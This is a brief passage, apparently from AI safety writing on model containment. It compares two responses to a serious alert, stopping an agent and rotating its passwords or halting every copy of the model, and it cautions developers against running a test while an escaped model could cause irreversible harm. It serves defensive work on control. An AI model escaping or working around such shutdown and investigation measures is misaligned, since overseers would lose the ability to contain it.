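| Response to a serious alert | Stop the agent and replace its passwords | Stop every copy of the model, then investigate |

Nobody can yet measure how much the safeguards in the right-hand column reduce the risk. If an escaped model could cause harm that its developer could neither tolerate nor undo, the developer should not run the test until there is stronger evidence that the safeguards will hold.
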